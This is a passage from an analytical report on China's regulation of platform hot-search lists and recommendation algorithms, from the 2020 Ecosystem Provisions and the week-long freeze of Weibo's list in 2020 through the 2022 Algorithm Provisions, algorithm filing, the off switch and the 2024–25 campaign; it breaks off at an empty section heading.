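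The draft also required platforms to build recommendation systems for personal feeds that "promote mainstream values", in the South China Morning Post's translation. The CAC replaced this phrase with the reference to Articles 10 and 11, which made it unclear whether promotion is compulsory.

The CAC also dropped fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious violations. It gave no public reason, but at the time a 1996 State Council notice capped fines created by departmental rules at 30,000 yuan unless the State Council approved more. China Media Project thought the change left the question of fines "ambiguous".

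The penalties for illegal information were fairly clear. Article 35 refers officials to existing laws, and the Cybersecurity Law as it then stood already allowed fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases where a platform failed to remove banned content. Platforms were harder to fine for harmful information in a key position. Under Article 36, a cyberspace office can summon the company, warn it and set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the office can make it stop updating information and can impose penalties under "relevant laws and administrative regulations". But the Cybersecurity Law's fine applied to content that a law or administrative regulation prohibited, and Article 7 mostly concerns lawful content.

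Freezing a list was therefore the most obvious sanction. Officials still use these rules, which China Daily (2025) describes as the legal basis for campaigns like the one that caught Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu in September 2025. The State Council also copied the idea of key positions in a regulation summarised by the Zhengzhou government. Since January 2024, platforms have had to keep content that may affect children's health out of front screens, pop-up windows and hot searches.

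### A divorce and a flood

Two invented stories show how the classes work. An actor and his wife are divorcing. On the same day, a river floods a county town, and volunteers take residents to safety by boat. Each story leads to several kinds of posts.

| Post | Class | As an ordinary post | On the hot-search list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The couple announce their divorce | None | May stay | May appear |
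| A gossip account spends three days hyping the actor's rumoured affair | Harmful | Platform must act, but need not clearly delete it | Must not appear |
| Somebody publishes the wife's medical records | Illegal | Platform must remove and report it | Must not appear |
| Volunteers rescue an elderly couple by boat | Encouraged | May stay | CAC encourages the platform to show it |
| A close-up video shows drowned bodies | Harmful | Platform must act, but need not clearly delete it | Must not appear |
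| An account invents a dam burst and causes panic | Illegal | Platform must remove and report it | Must not appear |

Article 7 of the 2020 text covers hyping (炒作) affairs, scandals and misconduct. A couple's short joint statement about their divorce is none of these, so a platform is free to rank it first.

The rule is harder to apply to hot-search lists because they show topics rather than posts. A user who taps "Actor's divorce", for example, sees the couple's statement mixed with gossip. The CAC did not explain how to classify a topic whose posts belong to different classes. A cautious operator would drop the whole topic from the list, hiding the lawful statement along with the gossip. It could instead keep the topic under a neutral title and remove the worst posts from the results page, but that takes more staff and carries more risk.

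A post about the flood can also fit two classes. A post from residents asking why the warning came late might help to answer a public concern, which Article 5 encourages, or an official might call it improper comment on a disaster. Article 7 does not explain what makes a comment improper.

### The June 2020 suspension of Weibo's list

The rules were three months old when the CAC punished Weibo over its handling of a scandal involving Jiang Fan, who ran Taobao and Tmall, the main Chinese shopping sites of the e-commerce group Alibaba. KrASIA's *Regulators punish Weibo for cutting info about Alibaba exec's scandal* reports that Jiang, at 35, was the group's youngest top executive. In April 2020 his wife publicly accused him of having an affair. After an internal investigation, Alibaba removed him from its partnership of senior managers and demoted him.

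Weibo users complained at the time that the platform was censoring posts on the subject, according to a Reuters report carried by motoring.co.za, *Microblog platform Weibo punished for interfering with communication* (2020). They had reason to be suspicious because Alibaba was one of Weibo's largest shareholders.

On 10 June the CAC directed its Beijing office to summon Weibo's managers. Its notice accused the company of "interfering with online communication order" in an incident involving a person surnamed Jiang, and of spreading illegal information. *Web Regulator Slams Weibo for 'Disturbing Online Order'* (Mowbray, 2020) reports that the CAC gave no details, so users had to guess that it meant Jiang Fan. The notice was still an official finding that Weibo had interfered with the spread of information.

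Weibo had to stop updating its hot-search list and its separate list of hot topics from 3 p.m. that day until 3 p.m. on 17 June, according to CCAS's *China's Cyber Administration Punishes Sina Weibo*. The CAC also told the Beijing office to fine the company and had Weibo discipline the staff responsible. Global Times reported that the regulator did not disclose the amount of the fine.

An executive's alleged affair is close to the kind of story that Article 7 requires platforms to keep off their hot-search lists, so Weibo could have claimed to be following the rules if it had demoted the story as hyped scandal. Regulators, who had punished the company in 2018 for showing too much gossip, were now punishing it over a story that users accused it of hiding.

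Article 22 is the most likely explanation, although the published accounts of the notice do not cite it. The article bars platforms from deleting posts or otherwise interfering with how information appears in order to infringe other people's rights or make illegal gains. A platform can demote a story for being vulgar, but demoting the same story to protect a shareholder would serve a private interest. After the summons, cyberspace officials stressed that a platform's internal review must not interfere with the normal presentation of information, Global Times reported. The regulator decides what counts as normal, so on this reading the CAC was defending its own authority over Weibo's rankings as much as the public's access to the news.

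The story was also a matter of public interest, since Alibaba had thought the accusations serious enough to investigate. But nobody published a record of the posts Weibo removed or the topics it held down, and the CAC announced no finding about Alibaba's influence. Cui and Kertész's data doesn't cover the start of the scandal, because they began recording the list in late May, about a month after it broke. The link to Alibaba's shareholding is therefore a reasonable inference but has not been established.

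State media disagreed about what Weibo had done wrong. *Sina Weibo answerable to its huge family* (Zhang, 2020), a comment piece in *China Daily*, presented the problem as misinformation on the platform. *Global Times* mentioned the scandal but also recalled complaints that people could easily pay to manipulate the rankings and that celebrities filled too many of the top places. Freezing the lists fit all these complaints, but it also hid every other topic on them for a week. Weibo restored the hot-search list on the afternoon of 17 June. *Weibo Reopens Trending Topics List But Some People Ask* (Chen, 2020) reported that some users were by then asking whether they had been better off without it.

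## 2021 to 2022: The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions

The CAC published a draft of the Algorithm Provisions on 27 August 2021, a little over a year after it froze Weibo's hot-search list. Four agencies signed the final text on 31 December, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. The earlier Ecosystem Provisions had mostly classified content and named the places on a platform where those classes matter. The Algorithm Provisions regulate the software that selects what appears in those places.

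In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Rogier Creemers, a modern China scholar at Leiden University, notes that the state already removed content through censorship and controlled its own propaganda. He saw the draft as the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control how all other content is presented and prioritized. The 2020 rules on key positions had begun to do this, but they left the promotion of approved content voluntary.

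### Five types of algorithm

Article 2 applies to companies that use "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. The term covers five types of software, including some that few people would call recommendation.

| Type in Article 2 | Example |
|---|---|
| Generation and synthesis | A tool that makes pictures or swaps faces in a video |
| Personalised recommendation | Douyin's feed |
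| Ranking and selection | Weibo's hot-search list |
| Search filtering | The order of posts on a search results page |
| Dispatch and decision-making | Software that assigns orders to delivery riders |

The list is open-ended because it closes with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on". The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the rules, as Matt Sheehan points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Creemers adds that the rules bind companies but not government bodies that use algorithms themselves.

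The third type matters most for hot-search lists. Article 12 of the Ecosystem Provisions, on recommendation models, applies only to personalised feeds, so it did not cover Weibo's main list. Under the Algorithm Provisions, platforms have the same duties for a shared list as for a personal feed. The new rules do not cover a front page that editors fill entirely by hand, although the Ecosystem Provisions apply to it.

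### From encouragement to duty

In DigiChina's translation, Article 6 requires companies to uphold the mainstream value orientation, "vigorously disseminate positive energy" and steer algorithms "upwards and in the direction of good". The Ecosystem Provisions use the phrase "positive energy" only when describing the purpose of online governance and when appealing to industry associations. Article 6 made spreading positive energy each company's own duty but did not define the term.

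Article 11 applies this duty to the key positions. It reuses much of the wording of the Ecosystem Provisions' article on key positions, also Article 11, but differs from it in several ways.

| | Ecosystem Provisions, Article 11 | Algorithm Provisions, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The CAC "encourages" platforms | Companies "shall" |
| What to show | The seven kinds of content in Article 5 | Information that conforms to the mainstream value orientation |
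| Where | Thirteen groups of services, each with its own places | Front pages and first screens, hot searches, selected items, ranking lists, pop-up windows and other key positions |
| Manual intervention | In Article 12, for personalised feeds only | For every service that the rules cover |
| Harmful information in these places | Banned | Not mentioned, but Article 9 refers companies back to the Ecosystem Provisions |

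The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions therefore turned encouragement into an obligation. The 2019 text only encouraged platforms to "actively present" positive information, although Sheehan describes it as already requiring them to do so.

The obligation is still hard to measure because "actively present" has no numerical threshold, such as a share of the list or a minimum time on screen. Weibo could argue that one pinned line above rank 1 is enough, and an official could reply that the 50 ranks below it are key positions too. The required content also became vaguer. Article 5 of the Ecosystem Provisions lists seven kinds, whereas "information that conforms to the mainstream value orientation" could mean those seven or anything that does not offend official values.

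Article 11 also requires companies to set up "mechanisms for manual intervention" so that staff can override the software, but it does not specify when they must do so. Sheehan's account of why the Party turned against Toutiao helps to explain the requirement. When newspapers and websites featured a story that officials disliked, the Party could always find the person who had chosen it, but Toutiao left that choice to an algorithm. Together with Article 11, Article 7 makes somebody answerable for the ranking again by giving companies "primary responsibility" for the security of their algorithms and requiring them to employ enough specialist staff for their size.

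### Limits on what a feed may do

Article 8 requires companies to review their recommendation models, data and results regularly, and bans models that break the law or violate ethics by, for example, leading users into addiction or excessive spending. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, asked in DigiChina's collection of expert comments how this ban fits with Douyin, whose algorithm serves video after video to keep people on the app. Article 8 sets no test, such as hours of use a day, for telling an addictive feed from a popular one.

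The suspicion behind the rule has some basis. An employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that whenever monthly users began to dip, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds, and the numbers recovered. This is one person's account of one company, but an outsider would struggle to notice such a change, and under Article 8 the company reviews itself. Article 28 is more useful because it lets the authorities inspect companies themselves and requires companies to keep logs and supply data.

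Article 10 covers user tags, the labels such as "football" or "cooking" that a platform uses to record each person's interests. A company may not turn keywords for illegal or harmful information into tags and recommend content based on them. If a user watches 30 videos about an actor's rumoured affair, the platform should not record "celebrity affairs" as an interest and recommend more. According to a Chinese legal commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the rule is likely to reduce users' exposure to vulgar material and help protect children. The commentary's examples include social apps that recommended sexualised videos to people who had searched for parenting topics.

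Toner's comments on users' right to see and delete their tags suggest a weakness in this approach. She noted that explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin chooses videos. Which videos a person watches, and for how long, matter at least as much. A modern feed can therefore learn that someone likes scandal without storing that word as a tag. A company can comply with Article 10 and change very little if the article covers only written labels. If it also covers patterns that software has learned, engineers would have to find and suppress them, which is much harder.

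Article 12 encourages companies to remove duplicates (去重, which some English versions mistranslate as "de-weighting") and to scatter similar items so that they do not appear in a row. The CSIS commentary praises these techniques as guard rails against information cocoons. They would make a feed less monotonous, but it could still contain ten different videos praising the same singer. Article 12 also encourages companies to make their rules for search, ranking and display easier to understand, though Weibo's published heat formula shows how little such an explanation can reveal. Article 16 requires companies to publish an algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. Article 17 requires them to offer users an off switch or an option without personal targeting. Under Article 24, services that can shape opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the CAC.

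Under Article 13, a service that carries news needs a state permit, may not generate fake news and may not spread news from organisations outside a "State-determined scope". A report from an unapproved outlet, however good, should therefore be excluded before a news feed's algorithm ranks anything. This also gives official media an advantage even without pinning or extra weight, since they are approved by definition and many of their competitors are not.

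Article 18 bars companies from using algorithms to make minors addicted, and from recommending content to them that could lead them to copy unsafe or antisocial behaviour or pick up bad habits. The Ecosystem Provisions already class such content as harmful, but mainly keep it out of key positions. Article 18 bans it from all recommendations to minors. The Ecosystem Provisions also only encourage platforms to develop special modes for young users, while under Article 18 companies are expected to provide such modes or similar services. The article does not explain how a company should recognise a child who uses a parent's account.

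### Article 14 and the problem of steering

Article 14 bans companies from using algorithms to register fake accounts, trade or manipulate accounts, or produce false likes, comments and reposts. It also bans them from using algorithms to block information, recommend it excessively, rig lists or search results, control hot searches, or otherwise interfere with how information appears, in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision.

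Article 14 goes further than Article 22 of the Ecosystem Provisions, the likely basis for the punishment of Weibo in 2020. Article 22 requires a regulator to show that a platform harmed somebody's rights or made an illegal gain, while under Article 14 influence on public opinion is enough, even if nobody profits. But Article 14 binds only companies that provide the algorithms, so to act against fan clubs and publicity firms that buy fake traffic, officials still need Article 24 of the Ecosystem Provisions, which covers users as well as platforms.

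Article 11 appears to require what Article 14 forbids. A company that pins an uplifting story above a hot-search list is controlling the list to influence what people think. Xi, in a sentence Wan quotes, said that algorithms should be steered with mainstream values to guide public opinion better. The CAC listed both duties in a single reply in its published answers on the rules in January 2022, but did not discuss how they fit together.

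Article 14 may ban interference only when it has a particular aim. English translations differ on this. DigiChina's puts an "or" between interfering with information and influencing opinion, which makes them separate offences. The CSIS translation presents the influence as a result of the interference, which is closer to the Chinese. The CAC's summary supports this reading, since it leaves out the methods and mentions only the aims of influencing opinion and evading supervision. But even on this reading, promoting positive energy would be a breach, because it is meant to influence opinion.

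Another answer distinguishes intervention by staff, which Article 11 calls for, from the use of algorithms, which Article 14 covers. On this reading, an editor may move a topic up by hand, but an engineer may not write code that does the same. This would be strange, because Article 6 explicitly requires companies to improve their recommendation systems and spread positive energy, so the provisions can hardly forbid software that does so, such as Kuaishou's positive-energy algorithm. This reading would also allow a company to bury a story under Article 14 as long as an employee did it manually.

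Under the third interpretation, whether steering is allowed depends on whose purpose it serves. A company may change a ranking when the rules call for it or the regulator wants it, but not for its own benefit or a client's. Official vocabulary fits this interpretation, since the Party describes its own work as guiding (引导) public opinion, whereas Article 14 forbids companies to influence (影响) it. The three interpretations give different results in some simple hypothetical cases.

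| What the company does | If the aim decides | If the method decides | If the authority behind it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pin a story about a village teacher | Banned, read literally | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software gives official media extra weight | Banned, read literally | Banned | Allowed |
| Staff remove a scandal about a shareholder | Banned | Outside Article 14 | Banned |
| Software adds an unmarked advertisement for a phone | Probably outside Article 14 | Banned | Banned |
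| Software demotes complaints about a late flood warning | Banned | Banned | Unclear |

Only the approach based on authority permits all the promotion that Articles 6 and 11 require, so officials probably apply something like it. A lawyer could reach a similar result by treating Article 11 as an exception to Article 14, because complying with one article should not violate another. The ban on harmful information in key positions would be a second exception, allowing platforms to demote hyped scandals.

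If the flood complaints are lawful and not harmful, neither exception covers them, and no published rule requires the company to hide them. If it hides them on its own initiative, an official may later approve because the posts were improper comment on a disaster, or may accuse the company of interfering with public opinion. A private instruction from a cyberspace office would probably protect the company from that office, but the public could not tell whether the demotion was lawful. A company in doubt has a strong reason to ask officials first or to copy the choices of state media.

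Foreign accounts of the rules emphasise different aims. South China Morning Post's *China's algorithm law takes effect to curb Big Tech's sway* presents them as an effort to reduce large companies' influence over online opinion. Bundtzen (2022), in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, sees an attempt to cement state control of online discourse, framed in language borrowed from democratic debates about platforms. The two accounts are compatible, because Article 14 takes some power over rankings away from companies and Article 11 requires them to use the rest for official ends.

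### What a breach costs

The penalty depends on which article a company breaks. Article 31 sets its own penalties for some violations, and Article 32 refers others to separate laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules.

| Breach | Penalty clause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rigging lists or faking likes (Article 14) | Article 31 | Warning or published criticism and an order to correct; then suspension of updates and a fine |
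| Addictive models (Article 8) or tags based on harmful keywords (Article 10) | Article 31 | The same |
| Failing to spread positive energy (Article 6) or to show mainstream content in key positions (Article 11) | Article 32 | Whatever other laws and rules provide |
| Unlicensed news (Article 13) or harmful recommendations to minors (Article 18) | Article 32 | Whatever other laws and rules provide |
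| Failing to remove duplicates or explain rankings (Article 12) | None | None |

Article 31 sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which apply only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The fines come with a suspension of updates, which usually hurts a large platform more than the fine does. If a law or administrative regulation already punishes the same conduct, officials must apply that law or regulation instead, which can mean a larger fine.

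For some articles, Article 32's reference to other laws is enough, because China has separate penalties for unlicensed news services and for companies that lead children into addiction. The reference is not enough for positive energy, as another invented case shows. A hot-search list carries 50 harmless entertainment topics and nothing about the Party, model workers or national achievements. An official wants to punish the operator for neglecting Article 11 and turns to Article 32.

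In 2022, an official who wanted to punish a platform because its hot-search list of 50 topics included no official content could first turn to the Cybersecurity Law. As it then stood, that law penalised platforms that failed to stop banned content, so it would not apply if none of the topics was banned. The official could then turn to the Ecosystem Provisions, a departmental rule. Article 36 penalises harmful information in key positions, so it would not apply if the list contained none. Article 37 penalises badly designed personalised feeds, but everyone sees the same hot-search list. The best remaining argument would be that Article 37 also covers platforms without a proper system for managing their pages, and that a list with no official content proves the system is poor.

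This argument could support a summons, a warning, a deadline and, in a serious case, a freeze on the list, but not a fine, because Article 37 again leaves further penalties to laws and administrative regulations. To impose a fine, the official could instead look for a weakness in the company's reviews or staffing, since Article 31 allows fines for breaches of Articles 7 and 8. The company could then pay a fine for poor management even though the real complaint was too little positive energy.

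The CAC's draft, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), set a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan for failing to promote mainstream content in key positions. The final text moved Article 11, which contains this duty, from the clause that sets fines to the clause that refers to other laws. The duty therefore became compulsory in 2022 without a fine of its own, although the provisions did set one for rigging lists. The CAC did not explain the change. It may have wanted to avoid overlap with the Ecosystem Provisions, or other agencies may have doubted that officials could measure the offence. Since 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has provided for higher fines, mainly for failures to deal with banned content.

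### What changed after the draft

The draft capped fines at 30,000 yuan, which was then the normal limit for departmental rules. Creemers called this minimal for companies with billions in turnover. He expected it to rise soon, because the legislature had just revised the law on administrative penalties. On 15 November 2021, a State Council notice raised the normal limit to 100,000 yuan. The CAC adopted the Algorithm Provisions the next day with that same maximum, so its drafters had probably been waiting for the notice or knew what it would contain.

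The final text also differs from the draft in other ways that matter to social platforms.

| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing agencies | CAC alone | CAC with the industry, police and market regulators |
| User tags | No tags from illegal or harmful keywords, and no discriminatory or biased tags | Only the ban on illegal and harmful keywords |
| Harmful information | Article 6 silent | Article 6 requires companies to prevent and resist it |
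| Removing duplicates and explaining rankings | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| News | No article | Permit, approved sources and a ban on synthetic fake news |
| Competition | Ban on favouring the company's own services, alongside the ban on rigging lists | Separate article on monopoly and unfair competition, with no mention of self-preference |
| Explanations to users | Users may demand an explanation and a remedy when an algorithm seriously affects them | Companies explain and bear liability "according to the law" |
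| Off switch | No direct fine | Covered by the fines in Article 31 |

After these changes, companies no longer had to explain their rankings under Article 12, but they faced heavier penalties for neglecting the off switch. Another commentary, translated by CSIS, highlights a new duty in Article 7 to set up technology ethics reviews and presents it as a way to make companies take ethical questions seriously.

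The deletion of the ban on discriminatory tags is harder to justify. The legal commentary on Article 10 argues that "discriminatory and biased" was too broad and elastic, and that a ban based on illegal and harmful keywords is easier to apply. But the category of harmful information is also elastic, since it includes a catch-all item. The CAC removed vague wording that would have protected users from companies while accepting it in a rule that helps the agency control content.

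A platform may not label a user as interested in scandal, but because of the deletion, Article 10 no longer stops it from labelling someone as poor or badly educated and choosing posts accordingly. Article 21 prevents companies from using such profiles to set unreasonable prices, but it does not cover the news, job advertisements or loan offers that a person sees.

### How the rules came to be made

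Sheehan traced the rules back from the final text through state media, official documents and conversations with people who had advised the drafters. He found an early source in a *People's Daily* editorial of 23 December 2016, published just after Zhang Yiming told *Caijing* that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief. Without naming the company, *People's Daily* replied that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an era of algorithms. About nine months later, the newspaper's website attacked Toutiao in three commentaries.

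After the punishments of 2018, the CAC turned to technical experts. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, led in practice by a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, to form a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with universities and large platforms and drafted a pledge for companies to protect user data, respect users' choices and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". By 2020 the committee's draft requirements for news recommendation had become a certificate that companies could apply for. The certificate did not fully protect companies legally, but they could learn from it roughly what the regulator would ask for.

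In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published a five-year plan for building a society under the rule of law. Its very long list of tasks included making rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan regards this as a success for the CAC, which had made itself the leading regulator on both subjects and then persuaded the Party's top leaders to take them up. In its answers of January 2022, the CAC cited the plan as the first reason for the Algorithm Provisions.

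The CAC's legal bureau seems to have written the text. Sheehan infers this from which office received the public comments, since the CAC does not say who writes its rules. The CAC has limited expertise in the technology and law of algorithms, so it relies on outsiders, and a single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts. Some only give their opinion, while others draft passages. A draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, other ministries, the public, and the ministries again.

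Outsiders clearly influenced some articles. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic. The story spread widely and angered the public, and advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that it had led directly to the article on workers. He attributes the new article on monopolies mostly to the market regulator, which was then pursuing large platforms and co-signed the final text.

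Sheehan argues from such cases that Xi and other leaders set only general priorities for China's AI rules, and that officials, academics, journalists and companies work out the content. The evidence is good for the rules on workers and competition, although some of it comes from advisers, who may overstate their own importance. It is weaker for the duties to promote. "Mainstream value orientation" was Xi's phrase, and comparing the draft with the final text shows how little room there was to discuss it. Months of consultation changed the size of the fines, the list of agencies and the rights of users, but the first paragraph of Article 6 did not change by a single character, and Article 11 lost only the word "content".

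## 2022 to 2025: Algorithm filing, the off switch and the campaign against algorithm abuses

From 1 March 2022, the Algorithm Provisions required companies to file certain algorithms with the CAC and to let users switch off personalised recommendation. These two duties are fairly concrete, while many others in the Provisions are hard to check. In April 2022 the CAC ordered its provincial offices to run a first campaign on algorithms, under a notice available in English as DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022). A second campaign, from November 2024 to February 2025, pushed platforms to explain their feeds and hot-search lists publicly.

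### How a company files an algorithm

The filing duty applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provisions set no minimum number of users. A 2018 CAC rule on security assessments uses the same phrase to describe forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, so every large social platform has to file. Companies file each algorithm separately, and Weibo's hot-search list therefore has its own entry.

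The company files through a CAC website, the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System. Asia Growth Partners' guide to the rules, *Algorithmic recommendation provisions*, gives the deadlines. Within 10 working days of launching the service, the company must supply its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish. The CAC then has 30 working days to register the algorithm and issue a number, or to refuse and give reasons. The company must report later changes within 10 working days and, if it closes the service, cancel the entry within 20 working days.

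Practice may be stricter than this timetable. In 蔡明's *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, the law firm Guantao tells companies that they must submit detailed reports for official review before the service goes online. For AI tools, a local cyberspace office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a digest of a WIRED article.

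The public sees little of what the company submits. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) worked out the rest from screenshots in the filing system's user manual.

| Information | Does the public see it? | Does the CAC receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic principles and operating mechanism | Yes, in a short summary | Yes |
| Name and source of each training dataset | No | Yes |
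| Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information | No | Yes |
| Security self-assessment, as a PDF | No | Yes |
| Algorithm strategy, risks and safeguards | No | Yes, but the manual does not show the questions |
| Source code | No | Apparently not |

The self-assessment is probably the most revealing document, but the manual does not explain what it must contain or what "security" means. Sheehan and Du suspect that it covers control over public expression, because companies have also registered algorithms that find and remove illegal content. According to 蔡明, companies in practice describe who manages algorithm security and how they monitor the software, handle emergencies and deal with violations. 蔡明 also advises them to explain how they prevent information cocoons and addiction, optionally with flow charts or pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program).

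Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gave the government direct access to the algorithms or their code, as some observers had assumed it would. They also doubt that the CAC had enough experts to understand everything it received, citing a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their work to officials. They still think the register helps the CAC see where it knows too little and then ask for more information.

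### Weibo's entry and the number of filings

The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most entries filled a single page with six short answers.

Weibo's entry for its hot-search list gives essentially the same heat formula the company published in August 2021, where "dissemination popularity" apparently means reads. Sheehan and Du say someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed it.

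The formula has no term for pinned, paid or demoted topics. Weibo also does not publish the four inputs for each topic, so a user who suspects that it has buried a scandal cannot use the formula to check.

Counts of later filings mix different registers. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* collected the CAC's algorithm registration records into a single spreadsheet. Using a version of this data, Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 tools for generating text, pictures, sound or video from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more added each month. The CAC was still announcing new lists of such algorithms in January 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published fifth CAC domestic deep synthesis service algorithm filing list*.

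Generative AI services that can shape public opinion also go through a separate procedure. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. None of these figures shows how many recommendation feeds or hot-search lists companies have filed, and there seems to be no reliable public count of these.

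### The off switch

By the time Article 17 took effect, the big apps had added a switch for personalised recommendation, usually somewhere in the settings.

Xiong Jie tested the off switches on Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao for a March 2022 article, which CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong works in IT and knew what to look for, but still needed a fair amount of time to find the option in several major apps. Zhihu had put it in its privacy centre. Xiong wrote that a control most users never find might as well not exist.

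On Zhihu, the switch stopped the narrow, personalised suggestions, but it also left much less in the feed. Xiong counted no more than three new items a day on the "Select" page, where answers from many days earlier kept reappearing and the first screen sometimes contained duplicates. Nothing from Zhihu's hot list, the busiest part of the site, ever appeared there.

Xiong suspected that Zhihu was making the unpersonalised feed dull to get users to turn personalisation back on. Xiong had only made a rough count on one app, and Zhihu may not have built a decent general feed in time. The missing hot list makes that explanation less likely, though, because Zhihu could easily have used it to fill the page.

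As a remedy, Xiong suggested that regulators consider requiring platforms to get a user's express permission before personalising anything. The model was the European Union's data protection law, which makes websites ask before they store cookies. China has kept the off switch instead, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026), a law firm's overview, still lists it among the current duties.

*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), which examines the rules from a copyright perspective, points out that when users switch off personalisation, a general recommendation algorithm remains in place and continues to discourage infringing content. That algorithm should also continue to promote positive energy, because Articles 6 and 11 apply to general rankings as well. Switching off personalisation may even give the operator's priorities more influence, since the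 software can no longer weigh them against what the user likes.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the switch across platforms since 2022, so the best later evidence is indirect. In the campaign that began in 2024, officials told platforms that turning off recommendation must not affect normal use, and that they must not keep showing pop-ups asking users to turn it back on, presumably because platforms were still doing such things. Xiong also foresaw that the companies' own audits of their algorithms would be hard to check. An inspector who finds one pornographic picture knows that a platform's review has failed, but the effects of a recommendation algorithm only appear in statistics covering many users over a long time.

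### The campaign of 2024 to 2025

The CAC announced the campaign on 24 November 2024, in a notice dated 12 November that it issued with the three ministries and agencies that had co-signed the Algorithm Provisions. 蔡明 describes both the notice and the checklist that came with it. The notice names five problems:

- repetitive recommendations that create information cocoons
- manipulation of ranking lists to hype topics
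- algorithms that harm delivery riders and similar workers in the pursuit of profit
- charging users different prices on the basis of their data
- a lack of algorithms that serve users well, especially children and old people

Companies had until the end of December to check themselves. Officials were to verify the results by the end of January and review the campaign's effects by 14 February 2025. MLex's *Chinese local authorities, major platforms respond to algorithm governance campaign* (2025) reported in early January that local authorities and major platforms were actively taking part.

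#### Information cocoons

The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in his 2006 book *Infotopia* that people who can choose their information pick what pleases them and gradually lose contact with other views. A cocoon in Sunstein's sense can form without an algorithm, although an algorithm can strengthen it by learning what someone likes and supplying more of it. Guantao's guide likewise attributes the cocoon to a combination of technology, the information environment and users' own psychology, and compares it to picky eating.

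赵 (2025), in a newspaper commentary on the abuse of algorithms, puts more of the blame on the software. He argues that it keeps reinforcing the same kind of content until users rarely see other opinions. In his view, this erodes the basis of social consensus and helps to explain the growing hostility online. The concern about consensus is close to the Party's worry about whether its messages reach people. Li (2024), in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms*, reports that the campaign aimed to prevent cocoons and to make companies promote "healthy content".

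The checklist asked platforms to do several things about cocoons:

- let users skip any screen that asks them to choose interests
- show users the interest tags behind their recommendations and let them manage these
- provide a "not interested" button and then recommend less of that kind of content
- remove duplicates and spread out similar items
- build a system against addiction and report on how well it works

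The last two items go further than the Algorithm Provisions. Article 12 only encouraged companies to remove duplicates and spread out similar items, while under the checklist they were expected to do both and to have results ready for inspectors. 蔡明 concludes that a company can no longer plead that its algorithm is a black box when officials ask how it prevents addiction.

User control can conflict with variety, however. Someone who presses "not interested" on every item about politics or foreign news will end up with a narrower feed, even if the platform follows the checklist exactly. A platform could also make a feed more varied without adding official content, or the reverse. Officials tend to treat user control, variety and official content as a single goal, but a platform has to choose among them when they conflict.

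#### Hot-search lists

Platforms had to publish the basic principle of their hot-search rankings, what the rankings are based on and the main factors, with examples. They also had to improve their detection of abnormal accounts and keep logs for inspectors, recording the time, each topic's rank and the data behind its heat score.

The logs matter more than the public explanation. In the invented list of five topics, the operator cut the score of an actor's divorce from 900 to 450, and the topic fell to number 4. A log of final scores alone would look correct, because the topic with 450 points would be just below one with 480. An inspector who had the searches, posts, reads and interaction rate could recalculate the score and find that it should have been 900. The checklist's wording, "data related to the calculation of heat", should cover these inputs.

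Only officials can make that comparison, because the checklist calls for platforms to supply the logs to "relevant departments" but does not call for publication. Inspectors could use the logs to catch a company that sells places or protects a shareholder. The public has no way to check the logs for topics that the CAC itself had asked the company to demote.

#### Results

The CAC announced the results on 22 May 2025. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reports that they showed some success but continuing problems, including unsatisfactory functions and poor recommended content. The CAC promised closer supervision and called governing algorithms a long-term task.

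On the same day, Dou (2025) reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* that several companies had begun to overhaul their algorithms and that Douyin had added a feature for users to evaluate their content preferences. To know whether such features weakened information cocoons, researchers would need to compare how varied people's feeds were before and after the changes.

The dispute over hot-search lists also continued after the campaign. Li Hongyang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment* that the CAC punished Weibo and Kuaishou in September 2025 for lists full of celebrity gossip. The CAC's later "negative list" for algorithms covers food delivery and other everyday services rather than social platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative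 list of algorithms*.

### Douyin explains its feed

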